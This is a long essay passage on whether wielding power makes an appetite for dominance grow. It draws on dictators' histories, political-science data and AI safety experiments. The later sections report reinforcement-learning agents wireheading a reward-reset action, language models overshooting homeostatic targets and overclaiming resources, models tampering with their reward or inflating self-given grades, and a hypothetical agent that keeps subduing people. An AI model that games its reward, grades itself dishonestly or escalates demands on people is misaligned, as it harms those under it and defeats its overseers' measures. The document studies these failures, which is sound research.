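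None of these studies directly tests whether people want deeper submission from others after they have had plenty of it. An experiment could give randomly chosen participants a secure position of command for several weeks and let them pay at intervals for stricter obedience or more subordinates. They should soon stop paying if the setpoint model is right, whereas if the ratchet model is right, they should pay more each time, and more than participants who spent those weeks as equals. This would raise ethical problems, which may be why researchers usually measure money, puzzle roles and seating instead.

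### An hour in charge and decades in charge

Short experiments can show that power causes a change, because they assign power at random. They are much worse at showing where the change leads. The leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment made 15 decisions, while a ruler who makes ten a day for 30 years makes about 110,000. If each decision made a person 0.1% more domineering, the total change after 15 decisions would be 1.5%, which no experiment of this size could detect. After a thousand decisions, the person would be 2.7 times as domineering as at the start. The flat second row of their table therefore rules out a rapid increase in dominance but not a slow one.

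Studies that last an hour could instead overstate the appeal of power. A student who has just become the boss of strangers may enjoy the role because it is new, and that enjoyment could fade within a month.

Power in the laboratory is also temporary, and the leader knows that the experimenter is in charge and that everyone will go home as equals. An experiment is too short for most of the changes that come with years of rule. For example, long-time rulers may have made enemies who would take revenge if they stepped down, and they might cling to power out of a well-founded fear of this, which a student in a secure experimental role has no reason to feel.

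Finally, random assignment gives power mostly to people who did not seek it, whereas those who hold power for decades have often fought hard to get it. If power strengthens the dominance drive only in a minority, as Redish suggested for drugs, the average effect on ordinary students would be a poor guide to how rulers change.

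## The record of rulers whom nobody could check

Historians can follow a ruler for decades, which no experimenter can do with a student. Some rulers asked more of their subjects as their power grew, and a few gave up power voluntarily. But the record mostly shows what rulers did and received, and rarely what they wanted. Many of its writers hated the ruler, feared him or hoped to profit from praising him.

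### Alexander

Alexander the Great, king of Macedon from 336 to 323 BC, never lost a major battle. Over his reign, he asked for more and more submission.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 331 BC | Visits the oracle of the god Ammon in Egypt and afterwards encourages the belief that he is the god's son |
| 330 BC | Starts wearing parts of Persian royal dress and holding court in the Persian style |
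| 327 BC | Tries to get Macedonians and Greeks to prostrate themselves before him |
| 324–323 BC | Greek cities debate or grant him divine honors, probably at his request |

The four steps came about one, three and three years apart. The demands became more extreme but not more frequent, though four steps are too few to say much about pace.

Alexander wanted Macedonians and Greeks to prostrate themselves before him, as Persians did before a superior, but Greeks did this only for gods. Callisthenes, the court historian, refused, and Alexander dropped the demand. Soon afterwards he arrested Callisthenes for supposedly encouraging a plot, and Callisthenes died a prisoner. Alexander may have enjoyed seeing people prostrate themselves, but he also had a practical motive, since Persian nobles might have lost respect for a king whose companions stayed on their feet.

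The earliest surviving narrative of Alexander's reign dates from about three hundred years after it. The Roman writer Curtius describes a good man ruined by success, a favorite theme of Roman moralists, so he had a reason to arrange events as a steady decline. Arrian, who mostly admired Alexander and relied on two men who had served under him, also describes the dispute over prostration, so it probably happened. The overall pattern of decline is less certain. The evidence for the last step, a formal order to worship him, is weaker. Stories of that order come from writers who lived centuries later, although Hyperides, an Athenian orator, complained about such worship within a year of Alexander's death.

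Arrian thought that Alexander would never have been content with what he had, and that if he had no other rival he would have competed with himself. This is almost exactly what the ratchet model or a moving setpoint would predict for an agent nobody can challenge, but Arrian was an admirer guessing about a man who had died over 400 years earlier. Alexander could also be challenged, since his army refused to march further into India in 326 BC and he had to turn back. He died at 32 while preparing to invade Arabia, so nobody knows whether he would have stopped.

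### Niyazov

Saparmurat Niyazov ran Turkmenistan from 1985 until his death in December 2006, first as head of its Communist Party and then as president. His demands are much easier to date because many became laws or monuments in public squares.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Takes the title Türkmenbaşy, "head of the Turkmen", and gives it to a port city as its new name |
| 1994 | Holds a referendum that extends his term to 2002 |
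| 1998 | Unveils a gold-plated statue of himself in the capital that turns to face the sun |
| 1999 | Becomes president for life |
| 2001 | Publishes the *Ruhnama*, a book of history and moral guidance that becomes compulsory in schools |
| 2002 | Renames the months, with January named after himself, April after his mother and September after the book |
| 2004 | Makes knowledge of the book part of the driving test |
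| 2006 | Announces that anyone who reads the book three times will go to heaven |

Two of the steps on this list fall in the five years from 1993 to 1997, four in the next five years, and two in the last four. That looks more like a burst in the middle of his rule than a steady acceleration, though a different choice of milestones would change the count.

The burst may have had causes other than a growing desire for tribute. The country's gas exports recovered from 1999 after a long stoppage, which gave him more money to spend on himself. Once he was president for life, he no longer had to worry about the end of his term. He could therefore have received more tribute without wanting it any more than before.

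Fear is a less convincing explanation for Niyazov's strangest steps, such as renaming the months. He did that before gunmen attacked his motorcade in November 2002, which led to mass arrests. He already had enemies, including a former foreign minister who had joined the opposition in 2001, but renaming the months would do little to prevent a coup unless he meant to find out who objected.

Much of what foreigners know about Niyazov comes from exiles, human rights groups and journalists who enjoyed the absurdity of his rule. They had more reason to report the golden statue than an ordinary week in the president's office. Their hostility could easily have distorted claims about his state of mind, but probably not the dates of laws and monuments.

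### Sulla and Diocletian

The Roman general Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and became dictator with no time limit. He had thousands of opponents killed, rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate, and then resigned sometime between 81 and 79 BC. He retired to the coast near Naples and died in 78 BC.

The historian Appian, writing some two centuries later, was amazed that Sulla gave up power after killing so many people to get it. He thought Sulla had had enough of war, of power and of Rome. That explanation fits the setpoint model, though Appian was guessing too.

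Sulla's conduct in retirement suggests that he lost interest in office more than in dominance. According to Plutarch, Sulla learned shortly before his death that a local official was delaying payment of a public debt. He summoned the man and had his servants strangle him. If the story is true, Sulla still expected people to obey him and was still willing to kill them if they didn't.

The emperor Diocletian came to power in AD 284 and abdicated on 1 May 305. He required people to prostrate themselves before him, which Alexander had tried and failed to do. When former colleagues asked him to return to power in 308, he reportedly told them that they wouldn't ask if they could see the vegetables he was growing. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated Diocletian for persecuting Christians, claimed that Diocletian's deputy Galerius had bullied him into resigning. Diocletian had also been seriously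 ill for months before he abdicated.

Diocletian's co-emperor Maximian abdicated on the same day, at Diocletian's insistence, but within two years was calling himself emperor again. His colleagues made him step down in 308, and he tried to retake power once more in 310. Both men had held the same office for about two decades, but only Diocletian stayed retired, so long possession of power evidently does not affect everyone in the same way.

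Sulla and Diocletian, who gave up power, differed from Alexander and Niyazov in several ways. Both had a project other than their own rule that they could regard as finished. Sulla had introduced a new constitution, and Diocletian had set up a system of four emperors. Both were near 60 when they left office, and both could expect to survive retirement. Sulla had settled tens of thousands of loyal veterans across Italy, and Diocletian had a fortified palace and successors he had helped promote.

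Modern dictators rarely have that assurance. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Geddes, Wright and Frantz report that 20% of dictators are in prison or dead within a year of losing office, and another fifth flee the country. Many who would like to step down may therefore be afraid to.

Sulla and Diocletian show that other wishes, such as a wish for rest, can eventually outweigh the desire to rule, as Hobbes expected of some secure kings. Their drive for dominance may never have weakened, though. Neither is an example of a ruler whose demands leveled off while he was in power. Diocletian's court became more elaborate during his reign, and Sulla's laws gave him whatever he asked for until he resigned.

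### Flattery inflation

All of these cases rest on the assumption that tributes grow because the ruler wants more of them, but tributes could also grow because the people who offer them compete with one another.

Xavier Márquez, a political scientist in New Zealand, calls this process flattery inflation. *Cult of personality*, from Victoria University of Wellington, describes it as the usual driver of leadership cults. Suppose a dictator wants to know which officials are loyal. Praise is a useful sign at first, because a secret opponent may not want to humiliate himself by praising a man he despises. But once everyone calls the leader wise, the word no longer helps him tell who is loyal. An ambitious official then calls him a genius, and the others have to follow, since anyone who still says "wise" now sounds lukewarm. Soon everyone says "genius", and officials need stronger praise to stand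 out.

Praise can escalate even if the ruler's desire for it stays the same or he finds it embarrassing. If each official tries to exceed last year's average by 10%, the average doubles about every seven years, and no official can safely be the first to stop. Romanians routinely called their dictator Nicolae Ceausescu "the Giant of the Carpathians" and "the Source of Our Light", an example that the Australian magazine Inside Story takes from Márquez's work.

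Flattery inflation fits part of Niyazov's story. He told foreign interviewers that he disliked seeing his portraits and statues in the streets, but that the people wanted them. He was probably not being honest, but officials had every reason to propose new honors, and his assemblies approved them with enthusiasm. Flattery inflation may also explain some of the worship of Alexander, since Greek cities that wanted favors from him had a reason to offer divine honors before their rivals did.

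Historians can separate the two mechanisms by looking at who proposed each tribute and who resisted it. If officials propose honors and the ruler only accepts them, competition among flatterers is enough to explain the growth. It cannot explain a demand that the ruler makes himself and his supporters resent. Alexander's attempt to introduce prostration looks more like such a demand, because it offended the Macedonian officers he relied on. But ancient writers say that flatterers at court had encouraged him.

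The two mechanisms can also reinforce each other. A ruler who hears stronger praise every year may get used to it, so that last year's praise sounds like an insult. His subjects' behavior has then raised his setpoint without his winning anything. Because of flattery inflation, bigger statues alone don't show that a ruler's appetite has grown.

### Despots in a hundred societies

Stories about four rulers prove little about rulers in general. For her book *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986), the anthropologist Laura Betzig studied how people settled conflicts in over a hundred societies. She wanted to know whether powerful men use their power to have more children, as she thought Darwin's theory predicted.

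D-PLACE, a database of the world's cultures, explains how she scored despotism in its entry *Despotic Bias in Conflict Resolution*. She scored a society as despotic if the person at the top could exploit his position to get extremely biased outcomes in conflicts of interest, and as not despotic if the bias was moderate and came from ordinary differences in strength, wealth or family connections.

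Betzig found that men in despotic societies, above all the rulers, had far more wives and concubines than men elsewhere. Some of the harems she describes held thousands of women, many more than any man could get to know. This counts against the idea that such rulers wanted a modest number and stopped when they reached it.

But she compared different societies, not the same ruler at different times. A king with a thousand wives may have wanted that many from the start, before he had the means to get them. Subjects also gave their daughters to kings to gain favor, so flattery inflation could have enlarged harems too. And a harem serves sexual desire, display and political alliance as well as dominance.

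Betzig's measure of despotism also has only two levels, so it cannot show whether a ruler who could already win every dispute went on to demand more. It leaves out how rulers treated slaves and members of their own households, over whom a despot's power was often most complete. Her study therefore supports the claim that rulers with more power take more, but it cannot show whether doing so strengthens their desire to take.

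### How autocrats accumulate power

Political scientists have better data on change over time, because they can score a dictatorship every year. They also have a theory of how a ruler can accumulate power without his desire for it growing.

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models a dictator who shares power with a group of allies. The dictator can use his position to take some of their power, and they can threaten him with a coup if he does. Svolik calls the dictatorship "contested" while that threat is credible. If the dictator takes enough power without provoking a successful coup, his allies can no longer remove him, and he becomes "established".

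Each successful step makes the next one easier. A dictator who gains control of the secret police can find out who is plotting, and once he has dismissed the plotters, he can fill their jobs with people who owe their positions to him. Hobbes described this growth in means.

Geddes and colleagues measured this process with an index of personal rule from 0 to 1. It combines eight signs that a dictator has taken power from his own allies, such as personal control of the security police, control over military promotions, and a party leadership that only approves his decisions.

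| Group and period | Average rise in the index for the same leader |
|---|---|
| First leader of a regime, first three years | Almost 0.09 |
| Later leaders of the same regime, first three years | Less than 0.02 |
| First leader of a regime, years four to ten | 0.07 |
| Later leaders of the same regime, years four to ten | About half as much |

For first leaders, growth slows from about 0.03 a year to about 0.01. This looks more like a drive approaching a limit than one growing without limit. But part of the slowdown may come from the method, because the statistical model uses the logarithm of years in office, which makes early years add more than later ones. The index also has a maximum, so once a dictator has all eight kinds of control, no further demand, such as Niyazov's renaming of January, can raise his score.

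Leaders also varied widely around these averages. Only about 41% of first leaders gained personal power in their first three years. Opportunity seems to have mattered a lot. After ten years, leaders who faced a highly divided army had gained 0.23 points, while those with a more united army had gained 0.12. Dictators with divided armies have weaker opponents, and there is no obvious reason why they would want power twice as much.

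Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, used the same data to study which steps dictators take and in what order. Average personal rule rises quickly in a leader's early years and more slowly after about 20 years. Most dictators who took steps to control appointments took the first within a year of coming to power. This suggests that many already wanted or needed more control when they arrived, rather than developing that wish through long success.

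Of 466 dictators, 93 took none of the eight steps. Two of them were Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union for 18 years, and Sangoulé Lamizana, who led what is now Burkina Faso for 14. The other 91 lasted an average of 2.7 years. Perhaps dictators who don't seize more power soon lose what they have, as Hobbes would have predicted. Or perhaps many of them fell before they had a chance to seize more.

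A larger group of 153 dictators took a first step to control the party or the government and never took a second. They ruled for ten years on average, a little longer than the typical dictator, so lack of time cannot explain all of these cases. Some may have turned to the army instead, and others may have faced strong resistance, but the result does not fit the idea that every success makes a ruler seek another.

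More recent research emphasizes opportunities to seize power. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of civil conflict temporarily changes what a dictator's allies can do and want to do, which lets him take power from them. If so, personal rule should grow in bursts after such events, not with each year of unbroken success. But these events also change a ruler's motives. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that a failed coup shows a dictator that he is in danger and weakens his opponents, so he could carry out a purge afterward because he is afraid or because he has the chance he was waiting for.

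Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study the gradual concentration of power in elected leaders as well as in dictators. This would help show how much of that concentration depends on weak institutions, but it would still measure leaders' power rather than their desire for it.

### Longer rule and worse rule

If ruling changes rulers for the worse, countries should suffer more the longer one person stays in charge. In *The Dictator Effect* (2012), Papaioannou and van Zanden tested this with data on 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. Each additional year a ruler had spent in office lowered annual economic growth by about 0.13 percentage points. After 20 years, that would take 2.6 points off annual growth, a large loss for a poor country.

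They offered two explanations in that version. An aging ruler may expect to be gone soon and start plundering the economy instead of building it up. Or he may fall into what they call a disinformation trap. People are afraid to give a powerful man bad news, so they tell him what he wants to hear. He knows this, so he stops trusting anyone, replaces independent colleagues with relatives, and makes worse and worse decisions. Neither explanation involves a stronger desire for dominance.

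*The dictator effect* (2014), the journal version, adds a third explanation, a change in the ruler's personality that Papaioannou and van Zanden call the winner effect. But figures for growth, inflation and the quality of institutions cannot show whether this change occurred, because a misinformed ruler and a power-hungry one can do the same damage.

They found harm from long rule in young states but not in countries with a long history of statehood, which makes personality change less likely as the main cause. If years of power changed a ruler's brain, they should do so in Egypt as well as in Zambia. Old institutions might contain the damage from such a change, but the data can be explained without assuming that the ruler changes.

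Concentrated power goes with slower economic growth. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in dictatorships with strong institutions, and 1.37% in dictatorships where one person or a small group held power. The gap persisted in many of its statistical models, but the growth figures don't show why it exists. The paper links it to low private investment, poor public services and conflict, and also mentions bad information as a possible cause. It compares types of government, not the early and late years of a single ruler, so a dictator who was equally domineering throughout his rule could produce the same result.

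### Hubris syndrome

In 2009, David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who had trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that holding power, especially power that comes with overwhelming success, can cause a personality disorder called hubris syndrome (Jarrett, 2009). They expected it in leaders who had held power for years with few constraints.

Owen and Davidson's list of 14 symptoms of hubris syndrome includes contempt for advice, excessive confidence, a habit of identifying oneself with the nation, and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. Diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including one of five that they considered unique to the syndrome. They studied a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and concluded that several had developed it, including Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

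If they are right, success changes people roughly as the ratchet model predicts. But they diagnosed the leaders from biographies, memoirs and news reports, and knew how each career had ended. Confidence that would seem bold in a successful leader may look like hubris in hindsight if it led to disaster. Owen had also spent decades in politics and had strong views on some of the people he diagnosed. A fairer test would have raters score the symptoms in anonymous transcripts from different years of a leader's career, without knowing the dates.

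Most of the symptoms concern judgment and self-image. A leader can believe that God is on her side without wanting to dominate anyone. Owen and Davidson were also unsure how the syndrome relates to narcissistic personality disorder, which begins much earlier in life. Some of their cases may therefore have been lifelong narcissists whose traits became more visible in office.

Owen said in a 2010 speech that the syndrome tends to fade as the person loses power. If a person's drive really weakens after office, then it can fall as well as rise, and constant exercise of power is what keeps it high. A ruler who never left office would therefore have no such decline. But retirement also removes opportunities to show the symptoms. A former prime minister, for example, no longer has a cabinet whose advice she could ignore. Sulla's treatment of the official who owed money suggests that the habit of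 command can outlast the office, at least in a man whom everyone still fears.

### Who gets power, keeps it and is remembered

As Russell pointed out, those who most desire power are the most likely to get it. Marcellus (2026), in *Identifying Autocratizers with Ignacio Arana Araya*, describes research on Latin American presidents which found that personality traits helped explain who behaved in an authoritarian way. If traits that presidents bring to office predict their power grabs, then holding office did not create all of their desire for power.

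Some of the best evidence that selection is not the whole explanation comes from men who were chosen because they seemed harmless. Geddes and colleagues describe several. Young nationalists in Malawi invited Hastings Banda to lead them because they assumed that a doctor who had spent more than 20 years abroad had no lasting political ambitions. He forced them out of government and ruled for over 30 years. In Benin, junior officers invited Mathieu Kérékou to lead their coup in 1972, and within three years he had pushed out the original plotters and jailed several of them.

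These men may have hidden their ambitions, or the plotters who chose them may have been poor judges of character. They may also have acted from fear, since a new dictator immediately has enemies. The examples are memorable because the plotters were so wrong, and nobody has counted how many figureheads stayed compliant.

Selection continues after rulers take office. Suppose half of all dictators score 0.2 on the index of personal rule throughout their careers and the other half score 0.6. The average is 0.4, but if everyone in the first group loses power after five years, it rises to 0.6 although no ruler has changed. Geddes and colleagues estimated the size of this distortion. When they compared all first leaders together, personal rule seemed to rise by nearly 0.15 in three years. When they followed each leader separately, the rise was almost 0.09. So about two fifths of the apparent growth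 came from differences between leaders, and the rest came from changes in individual leaders' rule.

Extreme rulers are also easier to remember. Many more people have heard that Niyazov renamed the months than have heard of Lamizana, who ruled for 14 years and took none of the steps that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda looked for. A historian who picks examples from memory would therefore find plenty of insatiable rulers even if they were rare.

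Age and illness can make a ruler's drive for dominance appear to fade or grow. Personal rule in China declined as Mao's health failed, and in Paraguay it declined in the 1980s as the aging Alfredo Stroessner's followers fought over who would succeed him. Neither decline shows that the ruler had stopped wanting more power. Similarly, an illness that causes paranoia could make an old ruler more demanding without making him want more power.

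The most serious problem is that almost none of these rulers were secure. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) write that no dictator is inherently safe in office. About two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by irregular means, and regime insiders removed more than two thirds of those. A dictator who demands more obedience may simply be trying to avoid being removed.

Even rulers who seem to have defeated everyone may not feel safe. Stalin had almost complete control over appointments and decisions in his last decade, according to Geddes and colleagues, and for most of that time he was also the victor of the Second World War. He still had leading officials shot in 1950, and by the time he died in 1953 his police were arresting doctors for an imaginary plot to murder Soviet leaders. He may have enjoyed frightening powerful men, or he may have believed in the plots.

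## Experiments on artificial agents with bounded and unbounded drives

Researchers who build artificial agents write the reward function themselves, whereas historians have to infer what a dictator wanted from what he did. Researchers can also place an agent in a world without rivals, while almost no dictator was ever safe. If they give the agent a setpoint, they can check whether it stops there.

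### Three needs and a reset button

Metoyer proved that there is a limit to how much reward an agent can get from relieving its needs. To see what agents learn from such a reward, Metoyer trained them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that turn out better than expected. In the main task, the agent moves around a small grid and has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns up to 1 point for finishing, depending on its speed.

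The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need ranges from 0 to 1, starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. Picking up the key or opening the door resets the matching need to zero, and each new view lowers the need for new views by 0.1. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

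In some runs, the agent could also take an action that set all three needs to zero. Researchers call such tampering with one's own reward signal "wireheading". The first use gives a reward of 0.75. A second use immediately afterwards gives nothing, and a later one only gives back what the agent lost as its needs grew.

The agent learned to finish the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, where the agent had to get through a locked door and pick up a ball, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the action and in none of 20 with it.

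The agents that failed did not seek ever more relief. In the main task, their drive averaged between 0.02 and 0.04, and they collected 93 to 96% of the most they could get from relief. The setpoint kept them satisfied but did not make them do what the designer wanted, and they otherwise behaved almost at random. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six. Depending on the settings, they used the reset on 6 to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions.

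### Why the agents failed

Metoyer blames the learning process, because the reward function favored finishing the task. An agent that never finishes can earn at most 0.75. On each of 200 layouts of each task, an agent that used the reset once or twice and then finished would have earned at least 1.46. In a simplified version of the main task, using the reset once was the best strategy when needs grew slowly, but it added only 0.012 to the total. Metoyer made most of these calculations after the experiments. They assume an agent that sees the whole grid, and the trained agents saw only part of it, but the gap between 0.75 and 1.46 is large.

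Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An untrained agent acting at random would use the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which would keep its needs low and earn it most of the available relief before it had learned anything. The frequent rewards for relief could then outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically early in training. In 77 of those it later failed, and in only 7 of the 77 did it first become even moderately successful. So most of the agents that failed never learned the task, rather than learning it and then losing interest.

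Penalizing the agent for each use of the reset solved the problem. Each row of the table shows results from 20 runs of the main task with slowly growing needs.

| Reward | Reset action | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | 11 | – |
| Task and needs | None | 20 | – |
| Task and needs | Free | 1 | 6.1% |
| Task and needs | Costs 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
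| Task and needs | Costs 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Task and needs | Costs 1 | 20 | 0% |

The needs helped the agent learn when it could not reset them, but when it could reset them without penalty, it did worse than with no needs. Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 for resetting to be too low and predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed. The experiments covered two small tasks and one learning algorithm, so the penalty that would work elsewhere could be very different.

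The effect of the penalty suggests a problem for an agent that nobody can challenge. Without resistance, subduing people might be as easy for it as the unpenalized reset in Metoyer's experiment. It could then keep subduing people even when its drive was close to zero, because it had never learned to do anything better. Unlike Metoyer's reset, which harmed nobody, a real agent's easiest way to relieve its drive might harm people.

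### Repetition with and without a setpoint

Some agents without a reset action also got stuck picking up and dropping the key over and over. None did so when their needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. Picking up the key relieved one need, but in the agents that Metoyer examined most closely, the other two needs rose almost to their maximum. These agents lost more reward than they gained.

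The agents' reward function had a setpoint, but they pursued it so poorly that an observer might conclude their drive for keys had no limit. This habit disappeared when Metoyer turned off a setting that rescales feedback within each batch of experience, and it did not last in the second task. Starting the agents close to the goal early in training made no difference, although Metoyer had suspected that they fell into the habit before finding the goal.

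Metoyer also tried a reward without a setpoint, a fixed bonus each time an event such as picking up the key happened. In all 20 runs, the agent kept repeating the rewarded act and picked up the key about 297 times per episode. It could pick up the key at most 320 times in 640 steps, because it had to drop the key before picking it up again. None of the 40 runs with needs ended this way when the rescaling was also turned off.

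This is good evidence that a setpoint can make a difference. It also separates Russell's claim that the desire for power is insatiable from his claim that it grows with exercise. The agent with the bonus was insatiable, since pick-ups never became less rewarding, but they never became more rewarding either. The agent learned what a pick-up was worth and then kept collecting keys nearly as fast as the rules allowed.

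### Tests for bounded goals

Metoyer's agents had a bounded reward that they could exploit. Other researchers have asked whether agents keep to a bounded goal when they can't exploit the reward. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes eight test environments for this and related problems, some of them developed with Joel Pyykkö. The environments build on homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a setpoint, so an agent that understands the goal should stop at the target.

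The environments test whether an agent fails by pushing a bounded quantity far past its target, pursuing one goal at the expense of others, ignoring safety limits or using up a shared resource. Pihlakas treats goals such as making money differently, because they have no natural upper limit. Each further unit is worth less than the one before, which gives the agent a reason to spread its efforts across its goals.

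A dominance drive could have either a target or diminishing returns. With a target, an agent would lose reward by subduing too many people. With diminishing returns, it would always gain something from subduing one more person, but at some point it would gain more from pursuing other goals. Under this second design, an agent would have no reason to stop if it had no other goals or could satisfy them without subduing fewer people.

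### Language models that drift past their targets

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, ran simpler tests on two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran each test ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model read the current values and its latest rewards as text, then replied with the amounts to consume. The researchers explained in the prompt that there was a target and that small deviations carried no penalty.

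With one bounded quantity, both models mostly kept it close to the target despite random changes up and down. With two independent quantities, both models sometimes pushed one quantity far beyond its target. The supply was unlimited, so only the model's own choices could stop the increase. The table shows the second quantity in one of GPT-4o mini's runs, where the target was 100.

| Step | Units consumed | Distance above the target |
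|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 26 | 20 | 284 |
| 34 | 30 | 381 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

Throughout these steps, the model kept the first quantity within a few units of its target. At step 99 it was 6 units too low, and at step 100 the model supplied exactly 6, so it could still regulate that quantity. In another run, GPT-4o mini regulated both quantities well for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume one of them and finished 227 units above the target.

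A related test gave the model two goals with no upper limit but diminishing returns. The model could divide ten units between them at each step, and an even split would have earned the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku started near an even split, but by step 11 it was giving all ten units to the first goal, and it was still doing so at step 100, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. A hint in the prompt that balance was beneficial improved results but did not prevent every failure. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini shifted from 5–5 to 0–10 one unit at a time and stayed there.

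#### How often the models failed

Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not report failure rates, because they wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, not rank the models. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in an online post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, that averages would hide the pattern, because failures began at different steps and a run that favored one goal would cancel out a run that favored the other. These are good reasons not to average the runs, but a count of failed runs would have avoided both problems.

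They say that some runs succeeded to the end and that a model usually did not recover once it began to drift, but they give no count, so it is hard to tell how typical the table above is. Both models were also small, so the results may not apply to the leading models at the end of 2026, which are far more capable.

#### A growing appetite or a copied pattern

The demands in the table grow as the ratchet model predicts, but two details suggest that the language model was continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. From step 31, almost every increase in its consumption of the second quantity was exactly 5 units. The divisions from 5–5 to 0–10 also changed by one unit at a time. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and a regular series of numbers is easy to continue.

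The model's rewards also got worse as it moved away from the target. These rewards were only text in its prompt and did not retrain it, so the runs could not have strengthened a drive the way reinforcement learning might.

In a third test, models harvested potatoes that grow back. GPT-4o mini sometimes harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, even when the field was full and it could have taken more. This also suggests that the model may have been copying its own earlier answers rather than acting greedily. Claude 3.5 Haiku did tend to take too many, though, so copying may not explain all the results.

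Imitation also does not explain why the models coped well with a single quantity, where they had just as many earlier answers to copy. A later abstract of *BioBlue* proposes imitation as the cause but calls this an open question. Hiding the model's earlier answers could test the idea. The current values were enough to choose a good action, so if imitation caused the drift, hiding the answers should stop it.

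If imitation is the cause, the results provide little evidence about whether an appetite grows when an agent satisfies it, but they do show that an agent's demands can escalate without a growing appetite. An agent that demanded more obedience each day because it had done so the day before would be just as bad for the people under it as one that did so because it wanted more.

#### Language models that can ask for too much

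Language models do not usually take everything they can get. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) had language models request shares of a common resource and counted how often a model with a limited need asked for exactly the maximum. When the models could see the maximum, those told to pursue their own interest asked for it in 7 of 256 decisions, and those told to maximize total welfare did so in 16 of 256. When the maximum was hidden, the counts were 0 and 2. A rule to request only what they needed reduced both counts to zero even when the maximum was visible.

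Removing the maximum altogether had a larger effect. When its goal was total welfare, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.64 on the study's measure of overclaiming without a maximum and 0.07 with a visible one. This comparison was not planned. The result fits the idea that outside limits restrain an agent's demands, but the agents demanded a resource, not obedience.

### Addiction-like behavior

In 2018, Vahid Behzadan, Roman Yampolskiy and Arslan Munir studied agents that learned to play Snake, a video game in which a growing snake looks for food. According to Metoyer, they worked out the conditions under which an agent would develop an "addictive" policy towards a drug-like reward. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action from prediction errors.

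An addictive policy of this kind need not involve a growing drive. In standard Q-learning, the value of an action settles at a finite level if rewards are limited and later rewards count for less. For example, if an agent earns 1 point per step and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, its future rewards are worth at most 100 points in total, however long it runs. The agent can prefer the drug to everything else even after the drug's value stops rising. Only a permanent prediction error, as in Redish's model, would keep that value rising.

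A later experiment by Yuri Burda and others (2019) came closer to a reward that an agent cannot learn to predict. They rewarded agents for encountering things the agents could not predict, then gave them a television showing unpredictable images and an action to change the channel. The television distracted the agents and slowed learning drastically, though some still learned the task. But the experiment does not demonstrate Redish's runaway growth, because the surprise was itself the reward and the agents could learn how much of it to expect.

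Researchers have since found related problems in more capable systems. Metoyer cites a study by Alexander Pan and others (2022) in which more capable agents exploited badly designed rewards more, and their behavior sometimes changed suddenly. Carson Denison and others (2024) found that language models trained in environments with exploitable rewards could go on to tamper with their own reward. In experiments by David Africa and Hans Ting (2025), models inflated the grades they gave themselves when their reward depended on those grades. In all three studies, agents found easier ways to get a reward, which doesn't require wanting the reward more over time.

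Gambling is a closer parallel to a contest, because the player can win or lose. Pihlakas and colleagues discuss an experiment by Seungpil Lee and others (2025) in which language models played slot machines. The models chased their losses and went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. An agent that always won would have no losses to chase, but the freedom to choose its own targets could still be dangerous, since it could raise them after every win.

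### What an experiment on dominance would need

None of these agents earned a reward for making others submit. Each of Metoyer's agents was alone in its grid, and the language models in *BioBlue* were regulating numbers. Applying the results to dominance therefore assumes that learning to subdue a rival works much like learning to pick up a key. This is plausible for a simple learning algorithm, which receives only a number as its reward, whatever earned it. But rivals also learn, and may submit sooner after repeated defeats, which would change how much effort each victory takes.

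Metoyer's experiment would be fairly easy to adapt. A weaker agent could replace the key, and its surrender could either relieve a need in the stronger agent or earn that agent a fixed bonus. Once the stronger agent had learned to compete against opponents that sometimes won, the experimenter could make every opponent surrender immediately and let the agent keep learning. If submission worked like the key, an agent with a bonus would subdue opponents almost as fast as the rules allowed, while an agent with a need would spend more time on other tasks. The experimenter could also offer several forms of surrender, some requiring the opponent to give up more, to test whether the agent came to demand greater submission.

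Even this experiment might not show whether winning strengthens the dominance drive. In Metoyer's runs, the agent's needs returned to 0.5 at the start of each episode, and the reward function never changed. The agent could get better at satisfying its drive, or value an action more as it learned what it was worth, but no victory could make the next one more rewarding.

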